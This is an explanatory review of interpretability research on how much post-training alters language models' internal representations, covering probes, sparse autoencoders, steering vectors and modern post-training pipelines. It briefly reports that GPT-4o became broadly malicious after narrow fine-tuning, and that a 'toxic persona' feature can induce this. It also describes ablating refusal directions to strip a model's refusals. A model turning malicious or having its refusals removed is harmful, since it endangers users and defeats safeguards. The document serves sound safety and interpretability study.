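# Does post-training still change a language model's internal representations only slightly? From early chat models to frontier models

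## Post-training, internal representations and what "small change" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers train one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the tokens in a very large body of text well. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a user's question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers.

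In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) argues that, if this is right, post-training should leave the network's internal representations largely intact and change how the network turns them into an answer.

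Much research practice relies on this picture. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain. Their main tool was a dictionary of 2.1 million features, which they trained on a subset of GPT-4o's pretraining data and applied to the post-trained model. They did this because they hypothesized that the representations crucial for generalization form during pretraining. Amplifying one of the features, which they named the toxic persona, produced malicious answers in ordinary GPT-4o, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. But such a dictionary holds only features that occur in pretraining text. If post-training had created a concept that this text never evokes, the dictionary would have no feature for it, and the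 procedure would not reveal the omission.

Researchers also apply conclusions from small open models to large closed ones, because outsiders can't examine the closed models directly. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version and compare the two, but for most frontier assistants, nobody outside the lab has the weights of either version.

### What each kind of training does to the weights

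Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on examples of good assistant behaviour. For prompts x and example responses y, the developer adjusts the weights θ to minimise −Σ log p_θ(y | x). This raises the probability of each token in the example responses, including tokens the model would almost never have chosen on its own.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common form, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against those from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference.

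In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the training objective as maximising the expected value of R − β·KL(π‖π_ref). Here R is the reward, the KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities π have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Some variants set β to zero.

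Post-training methods differ in how many weights they change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, 86% stayed the same. Their main explanation is that a model needs less correction when it trains on text close to what it would already write. The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed. The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix, and the change to each matrix had almost full rank, meaning it affected nearly every direction the matrix can act on.

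The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on how equality is tested. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight near 0.001, the next available value is only about 0.0000076 away, so their test could count a weight that had changed as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a relative test instead and found lower shares of unchanged weights, but still more after RLVR (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to 18.8%).

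Rounding explains part of what remains. Training software commonly keeps a higher-precision copy of each weight, and as *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) explains, the bfloat16 value changes only once the accumulated updates cross a rounding boundary. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. A count of unchanged weights therefore depends on both how far training moved the model and how coarsely bfloat16 rounds the weights.

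### Activations and the tools that read them

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer and token position, change with every text. Most research in this field studies the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces 3,200 of these vectors, or about 13 million numbers. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the vector at the last position after the final layer. Information about a text therefore has to reach the end of the prompt before it can affect the answer.

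A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about some property. The researcher collects activations h for, say, true and false statements and fits a vector w so that the product w·h is high for one class and low for the other. A concept direction is a similar vector. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes one for truthfulness by subtracting the mean activation over false statements from the mean over true ones. Adding this direction to the residual stream steers the model towards the concept, and projecting it out of every layer (ablation) removes the part of the concept that the direction represents.

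Probes and concept directions cover only concepts that someone thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding feature directions to produce a reconstruction x̂. The largest SAEs in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) turn an activation of 1,152 numbers into 262,144 coefficients. Training balances reconstruction error against the number or size of the active coefficients.

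Researchers score a dictionary in two main ways. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always guessing the mean. The second is recovered cross-entropy, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the formula (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H* is the prediction loss with the reconstruction, H_orig is the normal loss and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. A score of 1 means that the replacement leaves the loss unchanged.

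A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, here the base model and the assistant. Each feature has a direction in each model. If the direction in one model has almost no length, the feature counts as specific to the other.

### Five claims behind one phrase

"Post-training changes the representations only slightly" can mean any of the following.

1. Closeness: on the same text, the activations of base model and assistant lie close together.
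2. Reconstruction: a dictionary that someone trained on the base model still rebuilds the assistant's activations with low error.
3. Concept transfer: a given probe or concept direction from the base model still detects or steers its concept in the assistant, without retraining.
4. Few new features: the assistant has few features that the base model lacks.
5. Same computation: the assistant turns what it represents into an answer by the same steps as the base model. The last part of this, from represented information to answer, is the readout.

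The early studies directly supported some of these, including reconstruction, since base dictionaries usually still worked on the chat versions. The others don't follow from those results, and for closeness, simple geometry is enough to see why.

### What a cosine of 0.96 leaves open

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors with a cosine similarity as high as 0.96 can still differ noticeably. If an activation has length 1 both before and after post-training, and the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.96, the angle between them is about 16 degrees and the difference vector has length √(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28, more than a quarter of the activation's length.

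How this shift affects a concept depends on the shift's direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length 0.28 in a random direction typically changes the reading along any given probe direction by 0.28/√4096 = 0.28/64, or about 0.004. A shift of the same length along the probe direction changes the reading by the full 0.28, even though the cosine is 0.96 in both cases. The reading can then go from −0.14 to +0.14, which reverses the classification if the probe's threshold is zero.

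There is also little reason to expect post-training to shift representations at random. Developers post-train a model to change particular behaviours, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, and people often want to probe the concepts behind those behaviours. An average over all directions mostly covers directions that the training did not target, so it can understate how much those concepts changed.

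High cosines can also come from a component that all activations share. Suppose 96% of the squared length of every activation at some layer comes from a component that is the same for every text. Post-training could replace the remaining 4%, which contains everything that distinguishes one text from another, with something unrelated, and the cosine would still be 0.96.

Dictionary scores have a similar weakness. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by computing the FVU twice, once over the whole activation and once excluding the single direction of greatest variance. If that direction carries 90% of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly but misses half of the remaining variance, the FVU is 0.05 over the whole activation and 0.5 with that direction excluded.

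Some comparisons use centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which measures how similarly two models arrange a set of texts. CKA equals 1 even when one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other, although a rotation would make a probe trained on the base model give wrong results. Laubrock warns that with 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions, uncorrected CKA comes out too high, so values near 1 are weak evidence that two representations are the same.

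The size of a weight change also differs from the size of the change it causes in the representations. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so changing W by ΔW moves the output by ΔW·x. For a ΔW of a given overall size, how far the output moves depends on how ΔW lines up with the inputs that actually occur. With 4,096-dimensional inputs, a perfectly aligned change moves the output about 64 times as far as a random one, again the same factor.

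Experiments show that the number of weights changed can be a poor guide to how much a model's behavior changes. Earlier work had identified "Super Weights", single parameters whose removal degrades some models by orders of magnitude. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that training only 100 to 8,192 of these parameters reduced the accuracy of two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, to random guessing. Training equally many randomly chosen positions in the same layers improved accuracy. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, applied rotations that change the weights without changing the network's function. The finding that 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged is therefore compatible with almost any verdict on the five claims.

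### Where the claims come apart

Chopra gives a case in which activations stay close after fine-tuning but the features still shift. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on four tasks with at most 2,000 examples each. After training on MultiNLI, a set of inference problems, activations at layer 22 of 26 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with those from before training. When Chopra passed both sets of activations through the same frozen dictionary, the cosine similarity between the two lists of coefficients was 0.557.

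Some of that drop may be an artefact. Features in these dictionaries switch on at a threshold, so a slight shift can turn one on or off without much change in meaning. Chopra did not report whether the reconstructions got worse. The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the experiment measures further fine-tuning, not the step from base model to assistant. It still shows that cosine similarity can be high when the feature description is much less stable.

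Good reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with baselines in which some parts stayed frozen instead of learning from the data. The frozen versions matched the trained ones on cross-entropy loss. In one set of tests, freezing the decoder cut explained variance (1 minus FVU) from 0.81 to 0.43 or less, but the accuracy of single-feature probes fell only from 0.77 to about 0.70. Since a half-random dictionary can do this well on the model it was made for, a base model's dictionary doing well on an assistant is not enough to establish that its features mean the same thing there, let alone that the assistant has no new ones.

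Du and colleagues found that the representation of truthfulness transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version, but that of refusal did not. On statements about cities, a truthfulness probe from the base model classified the instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's own probe.

| Intervention on the instruct model | Refusals without it | With its own refusal direction | With the base model's refusal direction |
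|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Add the direction, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction was almost useless on the assistant. Du and colleagues counted refusals by keywords at the start of the response, which is crude, but a better measure would not close a gap between 100% and 8%. A study of truthfulness alone would have concluded that directions survive post-training, the opposite of what a study of refusal alone would have concluded.

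In the same work, Du and colleagues looked for where the models store facts by copying activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one and recording which copies flipped the answer. The resulting maps for the Llama base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on every dataset. When they copied activations between models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the instruct model, but those from the instruct model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the old representations of knowledge still function after post-training and that new ones have developed as well. Testing transfer only from base to instruct would have missed the new ones.

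The last claim, that the same computation produces the answer, is the hardest to test. Laubrock asked six open models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, and scored both their answers and linear probes with d′, which measures how well they separate true statements from false ones. Chance is 0, a negative value means that false statements are ranked above true ones, and the maximum with 748 pairs of statements was 4.54. In OLMo 2 7B, probes reached 4.54 both before and after post-training, and in the upper layers, probes from one checkpoint worked on the other without loss. The model's answers improved from 0.80 to 3.10. In Apertus 1.5 8B, probes were at the maximum throughout, while the answers went from −0.88 to 4.54. The base model had ranked the statements backwards even though the correct information was present at the position where it produced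 its answer.

Laubrock also transplanted activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, only at the tokens of the statement. At layer 12 this transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the statement itself, not only how it reads out that representation. A probe whose score is already at its maximum can't register such a change.

The measured change also depends on the position in the prompt. Laubrock moved probes between the base and final versions of all six models for a different judgment, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. At the tokens of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 d′ at any depth, although many of those probes were also at their maximum and could hardly have shown a larger loss. At the last position, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and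 1.9 d′.

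## The early studies and the models they examined

The first evidence that post-training changes little came from models' outputs rather than their internal representations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *LIMA* that if post-training mostly teaches a style, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, a small set of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in total, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

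Later that year, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) showed that a base model can behave much like an assistant without any change to its weights. The method, URIAL, puts the same prompt before every question, and the base model picks up an assistant's style from it. The paper also found that base and post-trained models gave the highest probability to the same next token at most positions.

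Both results concern only outputs, so neither bears directly on any of the five claims. They show that a small intervention is enough to get assistant-like answers from a base model, but the training a company gives its assistant could still change the model far more. Agreement on the most likely token is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any competent model can predict many tokens from the preceding text, such as the second half of a name.

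We also cannot tell from the number of training examples what changed inside the model. Only 13 of LIMA's training prompts were toxic or malicious, with responses that partly or fully refused, yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Refusal therefore took few examples to teach, but it was the concept whose direction did not transfer when Du and colleagues later compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

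Later papers raised similar objections. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, and don't measure how superficial alignment is. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis lacked precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". Its supporters cited three seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few weights have to change, and how much a prompt alone can do.

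### Steering vectors in Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built concept directions, which they call steering vectors, for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. For each behaviour, they took multiple-choice questions and appended either the answer that shows the behaviour or the one that shows its opposite. They averaged the difference between the two answers' activations at the answer letter to get the vector, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote its response.

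Panickssery and colleagues computed steering vectors separately for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors fell with depth, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. The base model's vectors also steered the chat model, most strongly when added between layers 10 and 15. The chat model's own vectors worked best around layer 13. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changed the model's representations less in these middle layers than in other layers.

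This result directly supports concept transfer, including for refusal, which seems to conflict with the failure that Du and colleagues found. The way the vectors were built may explain some of the difference. In the Llama 2 experiment, the prompt already contained the answer, so the base model only had to represent that a text picks the refusing option, not choose whether to refuse. Pretraining data contains plenty of refusals, so a base model could represent them without using that representation to choose its own response. But the models and the tests differed too, so this explanation remains a guess.

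### One circuit in four versions of Llama

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuned models compute an answer in the same way as their base model. The task was entity tracking, in which the model reads which of seven boxes each object is in ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

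In Llama-7B, they traced this ability to 72 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The heads form four groups that work in sequence. The first appears to read the structure of each statement, the second detects the position of the right object, the third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to retrieve the object. The model mostly tracks the answer's position in the text.

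They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing each remaining head's output with its average. One, Vicuna, is a chat model trained on conversations shared by users. The other two, Goat and FLoat, were trained on the same synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's training used LoRA, which adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix, while FLoat's changed the full weights.

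| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads only | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing would score 0.14, and random sets of the same number of heads scored close to zero. The old circuit therefore still worked in all three models, and in the two arithmetic models it scored higher than the full original Llama. But when Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads performed the same functions as the old ones.

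They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Replacing only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, so the base model could use the improved activations without adjustment. Du and colleagues later found that activations from an instruct model often failed in its base model, which suggests that compatibility depends on the task or the training.

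This result is the strongest early evidence for the "same computation" claim, but it is weaker evidence about assistants than the table suggests. Vicuna is the only one of the three models that was trained as an assistant, and its accuracy on the task was almost the same as Llama's (0.67 against 0.66). Chat training had barely changed this ability, so there was little reason for the circuit to change. Accuracy rose substantially only after arithmetic training, and the circuit then more than doubled in size. The method also left in place all feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, so it couldn't detect changes in what they contribute.

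### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

The most direct test of reconstruction came in 2024, when four interpretability researchers trained one SAE on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then applied each SAE to the other model. They did this for Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. They trained all the SAEs on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text, and ran the main tests on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from it, without chat formatting.

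For Mistral-7B, the SAEs had about 131,000 features and read the residual stream at layer 16.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 98.71% | 68.1% | 95 |
| Chat | Chat | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Base | Chat | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Chat | Base | 96.82% | 52.6% | 72 |

On the chat model, the base SAE recovers 98.85% of the loss, almost as much as the chat model's own SAE (99.01%). But the share of variance it leaves unexplained is about a quarter higher (0.391 versus 0.308), even though it also uses a quarter more features per token.

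Recovered loss hides this partly because of its scale. A score of zero corresponds to the loss with the activation set to zero, which is 10.37 for Mistral. A model guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary would have the same loss, since ln 32,000 ≈ 10.37. The chat model's normal loss is 1.70, so the scale covers 8.67 units, and almost any sensible reconstruction scores near the top. Even a score of 95% would mean the loss had risen from 1.70 to 2.13, which cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third on average.

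The measure also doesn't capture errors that have no effect on next-token prediction on the test text. Suppose post-training had added a feature that represents whether a request should be refused. If an SAE missed this feature, the model would still predict an encyclopedia article just as well using the SAE's reconstruction. But the omission would affect the variance score whenever the feature was active, even if it didn't affect next-token prediction.

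The swap also worked less well in the other direction, with the chat SAE explaining only 52.6% of the base model's variance, compared with 68.1% for the base model's own SAE. If post-training had only added features to an otherwise unchanged set, the chat SAE should have reconstructed the base model's activations well, so post-training probably changed some of the existing structure too. The number of active features rose in one direction and fell in the other, which could mean that the two models' activations differ in scale, but nobody tested this on Mistral.

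The researchers also tested Mistral's SAEs on chats, using about 50 instructions and the chat model's own responses. On the responses, the base SAE recovered 97.42% of the loss and explained 49.7% of the variance, compared with 97.67% and 54.4% for the chat SAE. The gap in variance is smaller here mostly because both SAEs did badly. Neither had seen any chats in training, so the chat SAE is a weak standard of comparison. On the users' messages the gap was wider, with the base SAE explaining 52.3% of the variance and the chat SAE 62.6%. Recovered loss is close to meaningless there. Instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict what users write, so replacing the activations with the chat SAE's reconstructions slightly improved the model's predictions.

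All these figures exclude tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text and some line breaks. These tokens make up less than 1% of the total, but they distort similarity scores, and the swapped SAEs couldn't reconstruct them. When they were included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the chat model's variance, and its mean squared error rose from 1,327 to 724,350. Recovered loss fell only from 98.85% to 98.38%.

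To repair the base SAE, the researchers trained it on the chat model's activations for only 5 million more tokens, compared with the 800 million that an SAE from scratch had needed. With no tokens excluded, the repaired SAE explained 65.4% of the variance and recovered 98.75% of the loss, with fewer active features than the chat SAE. So a base SAE is a very good starting point for a chat model. But the researchers didn't check whether the repaired features were still as interpretable, or whether their meaning had changed.

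### The Gemma exception

Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave results similar to Mistral's. The SAE trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B didn't transfer to the chat version. The researchers attributed this to the weights, which differed far more between Gemma's base and chat versions than between other models and their fine-tuned versions.

A second team followed this up with more specialised models, a Mistral-7B fine-tuned for maths and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python code. They used existing SAEs trained on the base models, along with the SAEs' training text.

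| Measure | Mistral-7B, maths | Gemma 2B, code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity of activations to the base model's | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Rise in loss with the base SAE, before and after fine-tuning | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Variance explained, before and after | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Mean correlation of each feature's activity before and after | 0.958 | 0.39 |

A value of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than eleven times what it would have been if the SAE had always output the mean activation. Almost half of the Gemma SAE's features had never fired on the base model, and nearly all of those now fired, though weakly in the sample that the team examined. About a tenth of the ordinary features still had a correlation above 0.8 with their earlier activity, so some may have kept their function even though the SAE as a whole could no longer reconstruct the model's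 activations. For Mistral, the loss again hardly changed, while the unexplained variance rose by almost a third, from 0.32 to 0.42.

The comparison is imperfect because the code model started from Gemma's instruct version and so had been fine-tuned twice since the base model, while the maths model had been fine-tuned only once. The SAE had already failed on Gemma's instruct version, so the code training may not have been the main cause of its failure on the code model. The team also tested only on general text, although people would use these models for maths and code.

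The large weight difference fits the failure but doesn't explain why Gemma's two versions were so far apart. A commenter on the follow-up, who described himself as a former Google employee, guessed that Google had distilled the 2B model from a larger one, and that the two versions came from separate distillations with different teachers, but he offered no documentation. Heavier post-training would fit the results equally well.

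Size alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the Qwen model is even smaller and showed no such failure. There is also evidence against an explanation that applies to all of Google's small models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that base SAEs transferred well to the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google's next generation.

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

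*Gemma Scope* is a public collection of SAEs for every layer of the base Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. To test whether these SAEs transfer to instruct models, Lieberum and colleagues also trained several SAEs on the instruct version of the 9B model, using pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting. They then compared both kinds of SAE on 1,024 responses written by the instruct model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the instruct SAEs did, but the difference in unexplained variance was larger. This is the same pattern as in Mistral, found in a newer model and on the model's own responses. The two results aren't fully independent, since two of the researchers worked on both projects.

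They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, but also adds some chat-specific features that have little influence on the next token. A base SAE would miss these new features, which would raise the unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss. If they are right, reconstruction can look good even when the "few new features" claim is false. Rescaling the instruct model's activations to match the average size of the base model's didn't help, so a difference in overall scale doesn't explain the gap, at least for Gemma 2.

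*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Llama-3.1-8B and tested the residual-stream SAEs on the instruct version, using about 4,000 real chats. It found no significant rise in loss or in the number of active features, except at the last layer. At one middle layer, the SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the instruct model's by 0.090.

*Llama Scope* warns that the chat task may simply be more robust to reconstruction errors, so the result doesn't establish that the SAE fits the instruct model better. The study also had no SAE trained on the instruct model for comparison. For this test, it reported loss and the number of active features but not explained variance, the measure that revealed the gap in Mistral and Gemma 2. *Llama Scope* therefore shows that base SAEs remain usable on a chat model from another family, but not how much they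 miss.

### How much post-training these models had

Light training could explain the results for LIMA, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and perhaps for the arithmetic models, but not for Llama 2 Chat. Meta gave that model extensive preference training through RLHF, and the base model's steering vectors still worked on it. At least some concepts therefore transferred despite post-training that was heavy by the standards of 2023.

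The transfer studies don't describe how most of the other models were post-trained. They used published chat models as they were, and none varied the amount of post-training while keeping the base model fixed. Goat and FLoat come closest, but they differ in how the weights were changed, not in how much data they were trained on. The early results therefore can't show whether transfer gets worse with more post-training, or whether Gemma v1 failed because it had more of it. The models whose internals were compared were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. LIMA has 65 billion, but the evidence from it is purely behavioural.

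| Model | Parameters | Training after the base model, as far as documented | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 65B | SFT on 1,000 examples | Behaviour only |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B | Fine-tuning and extensive RLHF | Concept transfer |
| Vicuna | 7B | SFT on user-shared conversations | Same computation |
| Goat | 7B | SFT on synthetic arithmetic, with LoRA | Same computation |
| FLoat | 7B | SFT on the same arithmetic data, full weights | Same computation |
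| Mistral-7B Instruct | 7B | Instruction tuning, amount not given | Reconstruction |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 0.5B | Chat training, amount not given | Reconstruction |
| Gemma v1 Instruct | 2B | Instruction tuning, amount not given | Reconstruction (failed) |
| Mistral-7B, maths version | 7B | Fine-tuning on maths, full weights | Closeness, reconstruction |
| Gemma v1, code version | 2B | Instruction tuning, then fine-tuning on Python code, full weights | Closeness, reconstruction (both poor) |
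| Gemma 2 Instruct | 2B and 9B | Instruction tuning, amount not given | Reconstruction |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | 8B | Instruction tuning, amount not given | Reconstruction, without a variance score |

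## How post-training grew after 2023, and how base models changed with it

Llama 2 Chat's post-training was heavy for its time. According to Meta's technical report, it began with SFT on 27,540 example responses from human annotators. Meta then ran five rounds of RLHF, using more than a million human judgments about which of two responses was better. Later pipelines usually have more stages, and models write most of the responses and do much of the judging.

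### What developers do now

For Llama 3 (2024), Meta ran six rounds of SFT and DPO. In each round, the best model so far wrote several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model picked one, and the chosen answers became SFT examples. Meta's report breaks this data down by topic but doesn't give its total size.

The most precise figures come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab that publishes its data and checkpoints for every stage. Ai2 first applied its Tülu 3 recipe, which adds RLVR after SFT and DPO, to Llama 3.1, and then adapted it for its own OLMo 2 models. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists 861,812 SFT examples, 371,767 preference pairs, and two RLVR stages with 29,689 and 7,499 prompts.

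Ai2's next family, Olmo 3, has a Think variant, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct variant, which answers directly. Both begin with SFT on long reasoning traces. Think then goes through DPO and RLVR, while Instruct gets a second round of SFT before its own DPO and RLVR. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put the first SFT stage at about 22 billion tokens, roughly 30,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset. In RLVR, the 32B Think model trained on another 18.7 billion tokens, and responses from Ai2's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

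Post-training for Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has four stages: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, SFT that mixes reasoning with direct answers, and reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. Only the largest models go through all four. Alibaba distilled the smaller models from larger ones, which it says took about a tenth of the GPU time of the four-stage process. Outside researchers mostly study small models because they need less compute to run, so their results on Qwen3 will often reflect the effects of distillation rather than those of the full pipeline.

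DeepSeek's pipelines also use models that are never released to users. For R1 (2025), the company first trained a reasoning model with SFT and reinforcement learning, then used it to write most of a new set of about 800,000 examples. It fine-tuned the original base model on these examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The first reinforcement learning run therefore affected R1's final weights only through the examples the first model wrote.

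*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' output probabilities on them. Training minimises Σ wᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ), where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight.

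DeepSeek also uses post-training to adapt V4 to storing many of its weights in 4 bits, so that it runs faster. Some of the difference between V4 and its base model may therefore come from lower precision rather than from training it to be an assistant.

| Model | Stages after the base model | Amount of data | Who wrote the responses | Post-training compute relative to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
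| LIMA (2023) | SFT | 1,000 examples | Mostly people | Not given |
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | SFT, five rounds of RLHF | 27,540 examples, over 1 million comparisons | People for SFT, models for RLHF | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (2024) | Six rounds of SFT and DPO | Total not given | Mostly earlier versions of the model | Not given |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 939,334 examples, 366,700 pairs | People and models | About 0.5% of operations (outside estimate) |
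| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | SFT, reinforcement learning | 1.5 million examples | Mostly models | 0.2% of GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT and reinforcement learning, twice | About 800,000 examples in the main SFT stage | Mostly models | About 5.5% of GPU-hours, including R1-Zero |
| Qwen3, largest models (2025) | SFT and reinforcement learning, twice | Total not given | Mostly models | Not given |
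| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 22 billion tokens in SFT, 19 billion in RLVR | Mostly models | 10.4% of GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | SFT twice, DPO, RLVR | 24 billion tokens in SFT, 0.6 billion in RLVR | Mostly models | 2.3% of GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Specialists, distillation, reinforcement learning | Total not given | Mostly models | Over 10% of cost |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Specialists, on-policy distillation | Not given | The model itself, in the final stage | Not given |

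OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish almost nothing about how they post-train their closed frontier models of 2026, and don't disclose the number of examples, the sequence of stages or the share of compute. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for 10–23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. That estimate separates final runs from experiments but doesn't show how compute is split between pretraining and post-training. It is therefore a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a closed frontier model has had more post-training relative to its size than Olmo 3 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

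### Compute shares and what they measure

DeepSeek's figures show the growth most clearly. The company reported about 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining. For R1 and R1-Zero, which start from V3's base model, it reported 147,000. A year after V3, it reported that V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. The V3 figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, since it leaves out the compute used to train the reasoning model that wrote some of V3's examples.

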